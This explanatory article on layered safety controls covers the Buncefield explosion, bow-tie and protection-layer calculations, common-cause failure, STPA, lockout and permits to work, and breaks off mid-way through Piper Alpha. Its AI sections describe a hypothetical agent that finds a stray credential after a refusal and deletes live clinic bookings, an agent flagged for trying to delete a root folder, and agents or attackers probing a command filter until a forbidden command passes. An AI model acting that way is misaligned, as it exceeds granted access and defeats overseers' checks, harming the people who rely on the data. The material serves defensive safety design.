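# Layered safety controls along the causal path of a harm: access limits, environment separation, action logging and realistic testing

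## How a harm unfolds and where controls can interrupt it

Layered protection is a safety engineering method in which people trace the steps that could lead to a harm and put controls at the steps where they can still stop it. Oil depots, nuclear power stations and hospitals use versions of it, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) have begun to apply it to programs that act on their own.

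A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as stored fuel, high voltage or a password that can delete a company's customer records. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone. The causal path is the sequence that starts with an initiating event, which may be a fault, a mistake or a deliberate action, and continues through further events and conditions until people get hurt or lose something they depend on. A layer is a control that can interrupt this path or limit the damage at its end.

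### A tank overfills

The Buncefield depot in Hemel Hempstead, England, stored petrol and aviation fuel that arrived by pipeline. On the evening of 10 December 2005, a delivery of unleaded petrol began to flow into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. *Buncefield* (2011), by the COMAH Competent Authority, Britain's regulator of major accident hazards, gives the sequence of events almost to the minute.

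At 3.05 the next morning the tank's gauge stuck. The level on the control-room screen went flat while the petrol kept rising. Three alarms depended on that gauge, so none of them could sound, and the supervisors habitually relied on the alarms. A separate switch higher up the tank was meant to close the pipeline valves and sound a final alarm automatically. It needed a padlock to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff apparently took the padlock for an anti-tamper device and left it off, and the switch did not work when it was needed. Shortly before the explosion, the flow in the pipeline also rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge.

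At 5.37 petrol began to spill from vents in the tank roof. *Buncefield investigation*, published by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, describes how engineers later built a full-scale replica of part of the tank top. They found that the fuel broke into a fairly fine spray, dragged air down with it and loaded that air with light hydrocarbons. There was no wind, and the vapour cloud spread until it was about 360 metres across and had reached a car park on the industrial estate next door. Tanker drivers and members of the public saw it and warned the staff. At 6.01 someone pressed the fire alarm button, which also started the firewater pump, and a spark from the pump probably lit the cloud.

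The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed no one. The regulators thought the toll might have been worse on a working day. The fire burned for five days. The bunds, walls around the tanks to hold spills, leaked at their joints and where pipes passed through them, and fuel and firefighting foam got into the groundwater.

The path runs from a delivery that nothing stops, through overfilling and release, to ignition and injury. The first spill came two and a half hours after the gauge stuck, and the explosion followed 24 minutes later. For most of that time, closing one valve would have stopped this sequence.

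### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers often draw the path to a harm as a bow-tie. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* traces the technique to the oil and gas industry, where companies developed it for safety cases, the documents in which an operator argues that an installation is safe enough. The knot in the middle is the "top event", the moment at which people lose control of the hazard. Lines run from the causes on the left to the knot, and from the knot to the possible consequences on the right. Barriers across the lines on the left prevent the loss of control, and those on the right reduce the consequences.

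Chambers, McCulloch and Li (2024), in *Visualising Risk Reduction*, drew a bow-tie diagram for a fictitious petrol tank, based largely on past accidents. Overfilling is at the centre, and the left side shows four causes: a delivery too large for the tank, petrol sent to the wrong tank, a failed isolation valve, and a failure to stop the supply in time. The controls against these are a calculation of the free space before the delivery starts, an operator who watches the level, a gauge alarm to which the operator responds, and an independent switch that shuts the inlet. The right side shows three outcomes: a fire that starts at once and might kill two people, a cloud that drifts before it ignites and might kill 50, and a spill that doesn't ignite but could reach rivers or aquifers. The controls on this side are bunds, distance between people and tanks, firefighting and emergency care.

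Two refinements to the bow-tie matter for Buncefield. Chambers and colleagues separate barriers from conditions that affect the outcome but were not put there as protection, such as calm weather or the chance of a spark. Under each barrier, they also list "degradation factors", the defects and errors that weaken it, such as the missing padlock. The regulators treat the stuck gauge as an immediate cause of the accident, but on this diagram it would be a failed barrier, and the cause would be the supply that nobody stopped. Chambers and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of causes and controls depends on who does the analysis. A bow-tie makes people write the path down so that others can dispute it.

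### Energy, barriers and levels

The diagram draws on an older idea. In 1961 James Gibson, an experimental psychologist at Cornell, argued that only an exchange of energy, whether mechanical, thermal, radiant, chemical or electrical, can injure a living body. William Haddon, a physician who later ran the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, independently reached much the same view three months afterwards. People trying to prevent injuries no longer had to start with the victim's shortcomings. They could ask where the energy was, how it escaped, and what stood between it and a person.

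*Advances in the Epidemiology of Injuries as a Basis for Public Policy* (Haddon, 1980) lists ten strategies that follow from this. By then, Haddon had extended them from energy to environmental hazards of every kind. Applying several of them, the operator of a fuel depot can store less fuel, prevent its release, slow the release with a shutoff valve, keep people away by distance or timing, or put a barrier between them and the fuel. The later strategies are to make whatever is at risk more resistant to damage, begin to counter the damage, and repair it.

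Haddon drew two conclusions that still shape the method. The first is that a control need not act at the start of the path. Polio vaccination acts late, and it works better than trying to keep children out of swimming pools. The second is that nobody needs to know every cause, since pasteurisation protects people from microbes that no one has identified in the milk. Haddon also held that measures work much better when they require no continuing effort from individuals, a point that *Preventing injuries by understanding energy damage* (Runyan and Baker, 2009) endorses. The switch at Buncefield supports this point, because it was supposed to need no effort from anybody but depended on a person who knew what the padlock was for.

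Nuclear engineers developed the same idea under the name defence in depth. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels, each of which comes into play if the one before it fails:

1. Prevent abnormal operation and failures, through cautious design and good construction.
2. Control abnormal operation and detect failures, through control and surveillance systems.
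3. Control the accidents that the designers planned for, through dedicated safety systems.
4. Control severe conditions beyond those plans, and limit their consequences.
5. Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material, through emergency response outside the plant.

Prevention comes first because a plant generally performs worse once it has left its normal state, which makes later measures less predictable. The advisory group also insisted that the levels be independent, so that one failure does not spread to the next, and that having several defences does not justify running a plant with one of them missing. The operator at Buncefield had run Tank 912 this way. According to the regulators, the failure of the tank's old high-level switch was known by the first week of April 2004, but the tank stayed in use until a new switch arrived in July. A later addendum, the IAEA's *Application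 of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), keeps the five levels but concludes from experience that plants need better independence between them and more attention to limiting damage as well as preventing it.

The best-known picture of how harm gets past barriers comes from the psychologist James Reason. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (2005) describes each barrier in his model as a slice of cheese with holes that open and close at random, and harm gets through when the holes line up. Reason divided the holes into active failures, which are errors and violations by front-line workers, and latent failures, which *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* (2023) illustrates with poor management decisions and flawed technical design. The missing padlock was a latent failure, present since the new switch was installed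 on the tank seventeen months before the fire.

The Swiss cheese model's assumption that holes line up by chance is doubtful. At Buncefield, the holes in the gauge and the switch both stemmed from weak oversight and poor logging of faults, and the regulators observed that each device's unreliability increased dependence on the other. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* (2025) classes Swiss cheese among the chain-of-events models and warns that the assumptions in an accident model shape the results of the analysis. An investigator who expects holes to line up by chance may not look for a common cause, which affects how much protection the second layer provides.

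### An agent deletes live data

An AI agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as a web search or a database command. The agent needs a credential to use most systems, which is a password, key or token that grants access. The live environment, or production, is the systems and data that real people depend on. A sandbox is a computing environment meant to keep a program's actions from affecting anything outside it.

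Suppose a company handles bookings for clinics, and an engineer asks an agent to clear old records out of a test database. The first command fails for lack of permission. The agent searches the project's files, finds a credential a colleague left there, and tries again with it. The credential also opens the live database, which has a similar name, and the agent sends the delete command there by mistake. A second later the bookings are gone. On Monday patients arrive at clinics that have no record of them, and some go without treatment.

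The path has the same form as the one at the depot. The hazard is the live data and a credential that can destroy it. The left side of the bow-tie shows the possible causes, such as a misread instruction, one name mistaken for another, or perhaps a hostile instruction that an outsider planted in a document the agent reads. The knot is the delete command running on live data. The right side shows the consequences, which are lost bookings, missed treatment and days of repair.

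Parts of this invented case are familiar to people who build agents. For *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers at IBM and had them draw a bow-tie for one risk their team had tried to reduce. Ten worried about attacks on the systems and data their agents could reach, or about damage the agents might do there. One described an agent that the company's cybersecurity team had flagged for trying to find and delete the root folder, which contains everything else on a machine. These recollections, all from one company, show that such attempts happen but not how often.

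Few people have traced paths like this from end to end for AI. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) found that published scenarios usually leave out part of the chain between hazard and harm, and that most attempts to estimate risk measure only a model's capabilities. Such a measurement would help very little in the clinic case, because any competent model can write a delete command. The damage depends on where the credential was stored, what it gave access to, and whether anyone had kept a copy of the bookings.

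Unlike petrol, which stays behind a sound wall, an agent that meets an obstacle can try another route, as the one in the example did, and this weakens the analogy. Developers in the IBM study typically wrote their rules into the prompt, the text that instructs the model, and one remarked that such rules are not really constraints because an agent can break them. A written rule works only while the agent keeps cooperating, and Haddon trusted that kind of measure least.

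### Four controls on the path

Access limits come earliest and determine whether the agent can take an action at all. If the agent's credential doesn't allow it to delete data, or if the database accepts a deletion only after a person approves it, the path ends before the knot. Access was also lax at the depot, where every member of the control-room staff could change any setting of the gauge system, including the alarm levels, although the regulators found no sign that this contributed to the accident. But Lee and colleagues found that developers often made their agents safer by taking away the autonomy that made them useful.

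Separation limits what an agent's actions can affect. If the agent had worked in a sandbox with a copy of the data and no network connection to the live database, the same mistaken command would have destroyed only the copy, and the stray credential would have been useless. Bunds (walls that contain spills) and empty ground around petrol tanks serve the same purpose, but at Buncefield the bunds leaked and there was an industrial estate next door.

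Records let people notice what is going wrong, stop it and repair it. An action log shows what the agent did, when, with whose authority and with what result, but it does not interrupt a harm by itself. The gauge on Tank 912 had stuck 14 times between the end of August and the night of the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by winding it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the contractor. None of the 14 failures was recorded in the site's electronic defect log, and the operations manager did not know how often the gauge stuck. Even complete entries would have helped only if someone had read them and taken the tank out of service. Chambers and colleagues' diagram reflects this by treating the gauge alarm and the operator's response together as the barrier.

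The response to an agent's actions usually has to be automatic. A supervisor at the depot had hours to act on a warning, but a delete command takes only a moment, and the data is gone by the time an alert reaches anyone. To act on the left side of the bow-tie, a program must watch for earlier signs, such as the refused command followed by a new credential, and suspend the agent when they appear. On the right side, engineers can use the log to identify the lost records, but they still need a backup to restore them.

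Realistic tests show whether the access limits, the separation and the response to records work as people actually use them, but the tests do not themselves block the path. At Buncefield, technicians periodically checked the high-level switch but afterwards left its lever unsecured, so the testing itself could disable the switch. The control-room screen also displayed a red emergency stop button for the tank valves, but no one had ever connected it. Several supervisors did not know that, and the contractor never tried the button. A realistic test for the booking company would run the agent in a replica of the company's systems, with a forgotten credential in the files, to check whether the deletion goes through and who learns of it in time to act.

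## How much protection several layers give together

Any of these controls can fail, so engineers need a way to judge whether a set of them is enough. In the process industries, they usually use layers of protection analysis. Dow and several other companies developed it in the 1990s with the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body. After Buncefield, it became the recommended method for British fuel depots.

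### The calculation

The analyst chooses one scenario with one outcome, such as an overfilled petrol tank whose vapour explodes. She estimates how many times a year something happens that would lead to this outcome if nothing stopped it. She then lists the layers that could stop it and gives each one a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that the layer does not work when something calls on it. Multiplying these figures gives the frequency of the harm:

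harm frequency = initiating frequency × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

If the result is higher than the company or its regulator will tolerate, she adds or improves a layer and recalculates.

Suppose a tank would overfill and explode once in ten years without protection, and it has two automatic shutdown systems that each fail once in 100 demands. The tank would then explode 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 times a year, or once in 100,000 years.

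Whether that is good enough depends on how many people would die. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, which British industry, unions and regulators drew up after the explosion, includes a table of tolerable frequencies. For an accident that would kill between 11 and 50 people, a frequency below once in ten million years is broadly acceptable. If the frequency is between that and once in 10,000 years, the operator must show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, which means looking for further improvements and making those that are worth their cost. The example tank falls within this range.

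Engineers grade automatic shutdown systems by safety integrity level. Under the international standard IEC 61508, a level 1 system has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) between 0.1 and 0.01. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 runs from 0.0001 to 0.00001. The level applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor to the valve, not to a single component. The standard also sets requirements against design faults, which figures for random breakdowns don't include.

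### Which layers count

The multiplication is easy to abuse because each extra layer listed makes the result look better. The Process Safety Leadership Group therefore lets analysts count a layer only if it is effective, independent and auditable.

An effective layer detects the problem, determines what to do and does it in time. An alarm only detects the problem, so the complete layer also includes the operator who hears it, the valve the operator closes, and enough time to close it. A layer's effectiveness also depends on the harm. A bund can keep petrol out of a river, but it cannot stop a vapour cloud from exploding.

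A layer is independent if it shares nothing important with the initiating event or any other layer. If the initiating event is a failed tank gauge, the analyst may not count an alarm that reads from that gauge. Under the strict version of the rule, two layers that share a sensor, a valve or a person count as one. A looser version lets the analyst count one layer that shares parts with the ordinary control system, but only if she can show that it is independent enough, and she may claim at most a tenfold reduction for it. It may be reasonable to expect an operator to respond to a separate alarm after a gauge fails, but much less so if the initiating event is that he forgot to stop the delivery.

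An auditable layer is one that people can check throughout its life, usually with a realistic functional test. The quality of that test affects what PFD the analyst can justify. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) reviewed depots' early studies after Buncefield and found that analysts had often broken these rules. Among other errors, they had underestimated human error, counted the benefit of the same person's work twice, and ignored shared causes of equipment failure.

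### A tank with five ways to overfill

Chambers, an HSE specialist who helped to write the guidance, gives a fuller example in *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (2020). A fictitious tank receives 50 deliveries of petrol a year from ships. Each delivery lasts 24 hours, so the tank is filling for 13.7% of the year.

The tank has three layers of protection, each with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1: a high-level alarm on the gauge that prompts the control-room operator to act, a separate level check by a field operator, and an automatic trip that shuts off the flow. Chambers also multiplies by 0.8 for the chance that the cloud ignites late enough to explode and by 0.03 for the chance of calm weather.

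| Initiating event | Times a year | Does the gauge alarm count? | Explosions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge sticks or reads low during filling | 0.0137 | No | 0.0000033 |
| Staff open the valves to the wrong tank | 0.25 | Yes | 0.0000060 |
| Staff miscalculate the free space | 0.25 | Yes | 0.0000060 |
| Ship sends too much petrol | 0.25 | Yes | 0.0000060 |
| Inlet valve fails open during filling | 0.00274 | No | 0.0000007 |
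| All five | 0.77 | | 0.0000220 |

The human errors dominate. Chambers assumes that staff choose the wrong tank once in 200 deliveries, or once in four years at 50 deliveries a year. The gauge alarm counts as protection against this mistake because the gauge is still working, but it doesn't count when the gauge has stuck or the valve the operator would close has failed.

Because an explosion could kill members of the public, Chambers sets the target at 0.0000001 a year. The total for the five events is about 220 times that, so the tank needs a further shutdown system that fails no more than once in about 220 demands, which is level 2. An analyst who considered the five events separately and designed for the worst would have asked only for level 1. Chambers had seen many studies that considered a single event and never looked for the others. He says his figures are typical of those companies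 submit, but he does not endorse them for use at any real site.

The example also shows how hard it is to keep layers independent. When the field operator finds the level too high, he stops the flow by setting off the automatic trip, which is the third layer, so a jammed trip valve would make both layers fail. If the analyst followed the strict rule and counted them as one layer, the total would be ten times higher and the tank would need a level 3 system.

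### When layers fail together

Multiplying the layers' probabilities of failure on demand (PFDs) is correct only if the failure of one layer doesn't make the failure of another more likely. A common cause failure, in which one cause makes several layers fail, breaks this assumption. For example, one badly trained technician may wire two sensors wrongly, or one flood may disable two pumps.

The simplest way to allow for this is to assume that a fixed share of each layer's failures comes from a cause that disables all the layers at once. Engineers call this share the beta factor. If it is 10% for the two shutdown systems in the first example, each with a PFD of 0.01, the chance that a common cause disables both is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. The chance that both fail separately is (0.9 × 0.01)², or 0.000081. The total is 0.001081, compared with 0.0001 from simple multiplication.

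With one initiating event in ten years, harm now occurs about once in 9,300 years, which is eleven times as often as before. That is just above the highest frequency that the Process Safety Leadership Group's table allows for any fatal accident. The same arithmetic shows which improvements are worth making:

| Arrangement, each layer with a PFD of 0.01 | Chance that all layers fail | Harm about once in |
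|---|---|---|
| Two layers, no shared causes | 0.0001 | 100,000 years |
| Two layers, 10% of failures shared | 0.0011 | 9,300 years |
| Three layers, 10% of failures shared by all | 0.0010 | 10,000 years |
| Two layers, 1% of failures shared | 0.0002 | 50,000 years |

A third layer with the same weakness adds almost nothing, because the shared cause disables it along with the others. Reducing the shared part from 10% to 1% makes the original pair more than five times as reliable. To do that, a company might buy the second system from another manufacturer, have different people maintain it, or base it on a different physical principle.

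Nuclear engineers have studied the problem longest. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace the first guideline for modelling it to the American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, concludes from operating experience and risk assessments that common causes contribute significantly to the unavailability of safety systems. Its analysts look for groups of components with the same purpose, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, but NRC staff warn that uncertainty about these groups can lead to overestimates of common-cause failure. Maintenance records from oil and gas facilities, however, suggest that the shared part of failures is larger than many data sources give. The 10% in the example is a round number, and a real plant's figure could be much higher or lower.

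### The gauge and the switch at Buncefield

Besides the supervisors' ordinary control of the filling, Tank 912 nominally had two layers of this kind: the gauge's alarms and the separate high-level switch.

Chambers assumes one dangerous gauge failure in ten years. The gauge on Tank 912 stuck 14 times in 102 days, or about 50 times a year, which is roughly 500 times the assumed rate, though most of these failures did no harm.

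The switch was no better. According to the COMAH Competent Authority, its test lever had three positions. Technicians raised the lever to test the switch and returned it to horizontal for normal use. The lowered position was useful only on tanks where the switch detected a low level, and on Tank 912 it disabled the switch. Without the padlock, the lever could fall into that position by itself. A PFD of 0.01 would have understated how likely this switch was to fail.

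The same contractor, Motherwell Control Systems, maintained the gauge and supplied and installed the switch, and the same managers had no system for monitoring the reliability of either. A search for shared parts would have missed this link, because no physical defect connected the two failures. One supervisor asked for a back-up switch because the gauges had become unreliable, but he evidently did not know that the installed switch had a problem too.

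Users elsewhere had also taken the padlock for a security device and left it off, until the investigation led to warnings. The manufacturer later added a pin that stopped the lever from dropping. According to HSE's *Buncefield response*, the courts ordered five companies to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs. The five included the site's operator, the contractor and the manufacturer.

### Objections to counting layers

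In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that more safety equipment makes a system safer. He argued that small failures in complex, tightly connected systems combine in ways that nobody foresees, and that safety devices add to the complexity. One of his cases was the Fermi reactor near Detroit, where in 1966 a piece of metal added for safety came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Buncefield is a smaller example, because the firefighting pump probably ignited the cloud.

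An analyst can include the harm a layer might do. The Process Safety Leadership Group warns that emergency equipment may ignite a cloud and that its operation is not independent of the overflow. The guidance also works through a vessel with a device that closes the outlet when the liquid runs low. If this device acts when it shouldn't, the liquid rises and may enter a pipe meant for vapour, so the guidance lists the false trip among the initiating events for a high level. This approach only covers side effects that someone has thought of. Perrow's point that people overlook some remains a good reason to prefer simple layers, such as an empty field between a tank and a house, which has very few ways to go wrong.

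Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that pressure to save money and effort gradually pushes an organisation towards the edge of safe operation. Having several layers can hide this movement. If someone neglects one layer, the others still prevent an accident, and the neglect becomes normal.

Much of what the COMAH Competent Authority reports about Buncefield fits this description. The terminal was handling four times as much fuel as in the late 1960s, and tank space was so short that supervisors sometimes let the level rise past the second alarm and occasionally past the third. Staff gave priority to two of the three pipelines because they feared a financial penalty for slowing them. Some supervisors worked 84 hours in seven days. Tank 911, a busy petrol tank next to the one that overflowed, ran for at least nine months without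 a working high-level switch. But some of the pressure came from the supervisors themselves, who resisted the hiring of a colleague because they would lose overtime pay. The judge who sentenced the companies blamed slackness and complacency more than cost cutting.

Audits are supposed to catch this kind of erosion. The Process Safety Leadership Group wants operators to ask how each layer could degrade, what to check, how often to check it, and how to confirm that the checks are done. It also warns that a study's assumptions, such as the number of deliveries a year, can go out of date without anyone redoing the calculation. Auditors at Buncefield had checked that management systems were in place but not whether anybody used them, so they credited the layers with protection they no longer provided.

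Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects to describing accidents as a chain of events. In her view, many accidents happen without any component failing, because parts that each work as designed interact unsafely. Her alternative, STAMP, treats safety as a control problem. A controller receives information from sensors, forms a picture of the process, and acts on the process through valves, commands or instructions. An accident happens when this arrangement no longer keeps the system within safe limits.

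Its method of analysis, STPA, starts from the losses people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. The analysts then diagram who controls what and what information comes back to each controller. They look for actions that would be unsafe to take, omit or mistime, and ask why a controller might do so.

At Buncefield, this method would have directed attention beyond the gauge and the switch, to problems that a new gauge would not have fixed. The supervisors could not see the flow rate in the two pipelines that others controlled. To stop those pipelines in an emergency, someone had to telephone another terminal or use a call point on the neighbouring site, unless the high-level switch stopped them automatically.

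Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply the method to AI. They list ways an AI system could cause each part of a control loop to go wrong, then try the list on an imagined intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. They stress that the AIs in a system can create a hazard even when every one of them operates exactly as its developers trained it. The invented booking agent is nearly such a case, because neither the access check nor the database malfunctioned when the database accepted a valid credential and deleted what the command specified.

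Barrett and colleagues study only a simple control loop. They leave out systems with several agents and systems in which people and AI share the controller's role, although many companies run agents in these ways. STPA also doesn't estimate frequencies, so an engineer can use it to find a dangerous interaction but not to judge whether a second shutdown system is worth its cost. An engineer can reasonably use STPA to find scenarios, then use layers of protection analysis for those in which identifiable layers stand between a cause and a harm. Some writers whom Barrett and colleagues survey go further and argue that the usual probability methods do not apply to loss of control over AI.

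### What carries over to AI agents

The rules about which layers count carry over well. If the initiating event is that the booking agent misreads its instructions, a line in the prompt forbidding it to touch live data gets no credit, just as an alarm that depends on a gauge gets none when the gauge sticks. A log alone is not a complete layer either. A second copy of the same model that checks the first one's commands shares its training and probably many of its mistakes, so under the strict rule the two count as one layer.

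Frequency calculations also work for agents, at least for ordinary mistakes. Suppose an agent confuses a test database with a live one once in 100,000 tasks, and the company gives it a million tasks a year. There would be ten initiating events a year. Two independent layers, each with a PFD of 0.01, would reduce the harm to once in 1,000 years. If the layers shared 10% of their failures, the harm would happen about once in 90 years. An agent with a very low error rate can still trigger the layers behind it often, because it performs so many tasks.

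Developers also rely on layers inside the model, created by training meant to make it behave well. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask whether these training techniques would fail under the same conditions. They begin with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures coincide perfectly, the probability stays at 0.1, and nine of the techniques add no protection. Between these extremes, a beta factor of 0.1 would mean that a tenth of each technique's failures came from a cause common to all ten. The combined probability would then be about 0.01, a hundred million times the independent figure.

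Dung and Mai then compare seven real proposals. In three of them a judge or supervisor steers the training directly:

- In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and training favours the kind they prefer.
- Reinforcement learning from AI feedback gives the rating to another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong generalisation uses a weaker supervisor to train a more capable model.

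The other four are more varied. In debate, two models argue before a human judge. Representation engineering alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Iterated amplification has a person divide hard tasks among weaker AIs and trains a stronger one on the combined work. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.

They assess these against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. Developers may be unwilling to pay for it, or AI capabilities may become extreme or jump suddenly. Models may learn early on to fake good behaviour, or collude with each other. Training on a narrow bad task, such as writing insecure code, may make a model misbehave much more widely. Judging work may be no easier than doing it. A model may also generalise from its safety training in a dangerous way in new situations.

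The three feedback techniques, which are also the cheapest, share five of the seven weaknesses: jumps in capability, faked good behaviour, the spread of narrow bad training, work that is hard to judge, and dangerous generalisation. A developer who combines all three therefore gets protection closer to one layer than to three. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, since the analysis clearly assigns only dangerous generalisation to both. Only Scientist AI avoids that weakness, but Dung and Mai expect it to produce less capable systems for the foreseeable future, which would give companies a strong reason not to use it.

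Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and these judgements rest on reasoning and published work, not measured failure rates. The analysis is also inconsistent about iterated amplification, which the table marks as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion but the text says may be prone to both. Dung and Mai deliberately leave out monitoring and other controls that limit the damage a badly trained model can do. Independence may be easier to find among those controls, since a missing permission blocks a command whatever the model has learned.

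### When something looks for the gaps

A layer's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the demands it meets. Petrol rises in a tank the same way whether or not the switch works, so if conditions stay the same, last year's failures are a fair guide to next year's.

That guide fails for an agent that keeps trying after a refusal. Suppose a filter checks the agent's commands and misses 1% of the possible ways to write a forbidden deletion. If the agent writes such a command by accident and tries only once, the filter's PFD is 0.01. If it tries 100 different ways, chosen at random, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With 300 tries it is 95%. An outsider who has practised on a copy of the filter can plant a version of the command that gets through the first time, which raises the probability of failure to nearly 1 even though the filter is the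 same.

Searching also weakens the protection that comes from combining layers. Two independent filters that each miss 1% would together let through one attempt in 10,000, so an agent guessing blindly would need about 10,000 tries on average. If the error message reveals which filter refused the command, the agent can find wording that passes the first filter, which takes about 100 tries, then keep the part that worked and vary the rest until the command passes the second. If the two parts of the wording can vary separately, this takes about 200 tries in all, because the tries needed for each filter are added instead of multiplied.

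People can still measure such a layer by having a skilled tester attack it and recording how many attempts it withstands. But the result holds only for that tester, with that much time and information. A more capable model may find gaps the tester missed, and developers replace their models within months, whereas a valve of a known type can stay in service for years while engineers collect data on it.

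This gives designers a reason to limit the agent's search for wording that gets past the filter. If the company suspends the agent after its first refused command, the agent gets only one attempt, and the filter's PFD returns to 0.01, provided the agent has had no chance to practise. Allowing three attempts raises it to about 0.03. If the agent's credential doesn't permit it to delete anything, no wording will work, and the remaining danger is that the agent finds a different credential.

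## Access limits in hazardous industries

Factories often use a padlock where a computer system would withhold a permission. A machine that has stopped for repair can kill the person working inside it if a colleague switches it on. Lockout prevents this by putting a lock on the switch or valve that feeds the machine, so nobody can restart it until the person at risk removes the lock.

### Lockout, step by step

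The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US federal regulator of workplace safety, requires employers to control the energy in machines during most servicing work. Its rule, *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)*, covers electricity, hydraulic pressure, compressed air, heat, chemicals and any other energy that could hurt a worker.

Suppose a mechanic has to reach into a hydraulic press. OSHA (2019) requires her to know beforehand what energy the press uses and how to control it. She shuts the press down in the normal way, then isolates it by opening the electrical disconnect switch and closing the hydraulic valve. The stop button isn't enough because it only signals a control circuit and doesn't physically block the energy. She puts her own lock, marked with her name, on both the switch and the valve, and keeps the keys.

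The press can still crush her, because its ram may be raised and its hoses full of pressurised oil, so she blocks or lowers the ram and bleeds off the pressure. If the pressure could build up again, she has to keep checking it throughout the job. Before reaching in, she checks that the isolation has worked, typically by trying the start button.

To restore the power, she clears away her tools, checks that the press is intact and that everyone is out of the way, then removes her locks and tells the operators before anyone starts the machine. If several people are working on the press, each attaches a personal lock to a shared lockbox, and the power stays off until the last of them has finished. If she goes home and forgets her lock, her employer may remove it only under a documented procedure that includes confirming she has left the site. The employer must also make every reasonable effort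 to tell her that the lock is gone, and make sure she knows before she resumes work.

Some switches can't take a lock, and for these OSHA accepts a tag with a warning such as "Do Not Start". After a court sent the rule back for better justification, OSHA (1993) defended its preference for locks because they are less likely to fail through human error. Workers who use tags must learn that a tag doesn't physically restrain anything and can give a false sense of security. An employer who uses a tag where a lock would fit must show that the tag is as safe as a lock, for instance by also removing the valve handle.

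### What lockout has achieved

NIOSH, the American research institute for occupational safety, investigated 185 deaths during installation, maintenance and repair between 1982 and 2006. Failure to completely cut off, block or release hazardous energy contributed to 142 of them (77%). The share among all such deaths may differ, because the figures cover only deaths that NIOSH investigated in 20 states.

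Evidence on the rule itself is weaker. In OSHA's *Control of Hazardous Energy Sources (Lockout/Tagout)* (1989), the notice that introduced it, officials expected it to prevent more than 100 deaths a year. Eleven years later, OSHA's *The Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (2000) reviewed three sets of data:

| Data | Finding |
|---|---|
| Car workers' union, 1989–1997 | Lockout-related deaths fell by 20% a year |
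| Steelworkers' union, ten companies, 1990–1997 | Lockout-related deaths fell by 55% in all |
| Maine wood industry, 157 injured and 251 uninjured workers | Injured workers were about a third as likely to work somewhere with a lockout programme |

The car workers' figures begin only when the rule did, so they can't show whether deaths were already falling. The steelworkers' figures give lockout deaths only as a share of all deaths. In Maine, companies with a lockout programme may also have been more careful in other ways, and OSHA acknowledges that the study doesn't establish a direct link. The review's numbers are also inconsistent. A fall of 20% a year for eight years would come to more than 80%, yet OSHA's summary gives the reduction in the two industries as "20% to 55%". The data are consistent with a large benefit but don't establish its size. Compliance was also poor, since the rule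 was generally among the five that inspectors most often cited for violations.

### Permits to work

Lockout is simplest when one person works on one machine. On an oil platform or in a chemical plant, many jobs go on at once and affect each other, and different people run and repair the same pump. These sites use a permit to work, a signed document that specifies the work allowed, the equipment, the time and the precautions. HSE's *Why are permit to work systems important?* describes permits as a means of communication between the people who manage and run a site and those who do the work.

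The maintenance crew usually starts by requesting a permit. Someone responsible for the part of the plant where they will work assesses the dangers and decides what the operators must isolate. Once the operators have isolated it, that person issues the permit, and the crew members sign to show that they understand the risks. The permit then goes on display so that operators can see which equipment is out of use.

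If the job outlasts the shift, the crew must leave the equipment safe and give the next shift clear instructions. When the work is complete, the crew sign off the permit and an operator inspects the job. The isolation should stay in place, and the equipment out of service, until both are done. HSE also wants related permits linked, and warns that issuing a permit does not by itself make a job safe.

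### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was a North Sea oil platform operated by the American company Occidental. Two pumps, A and B, moved condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, into the export pipeline. On 6 July 1988, pump A was out of service for maintenance and only pump B was running.

*"Background" to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) summarises what witnesses told the public inquiry about the permits for pump A. Two were open, one for the pump and one for its relief valve, which a crew removed for testing in the early afternoon. The control room normally kept permits in pigeonholes by location, and the valve was in a module one level above the pump, so the two permits would have been in different places. The crew finished the test but had no time to put the valve back, and a metal plate covered the open pipe overnight. Their supervisor suspended the valve permit and returned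 it to the control room around shift change. Suspended permits normally went to the Safety Office.

The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) summarizes the report of the inquiry led by the judge Lord Cullen. The supervisor did not tell the operators the status of the valve job. The outgoing shift discussed the pump but not the valve, and neither the control room log nor the maintenance log had an entry about the valve.

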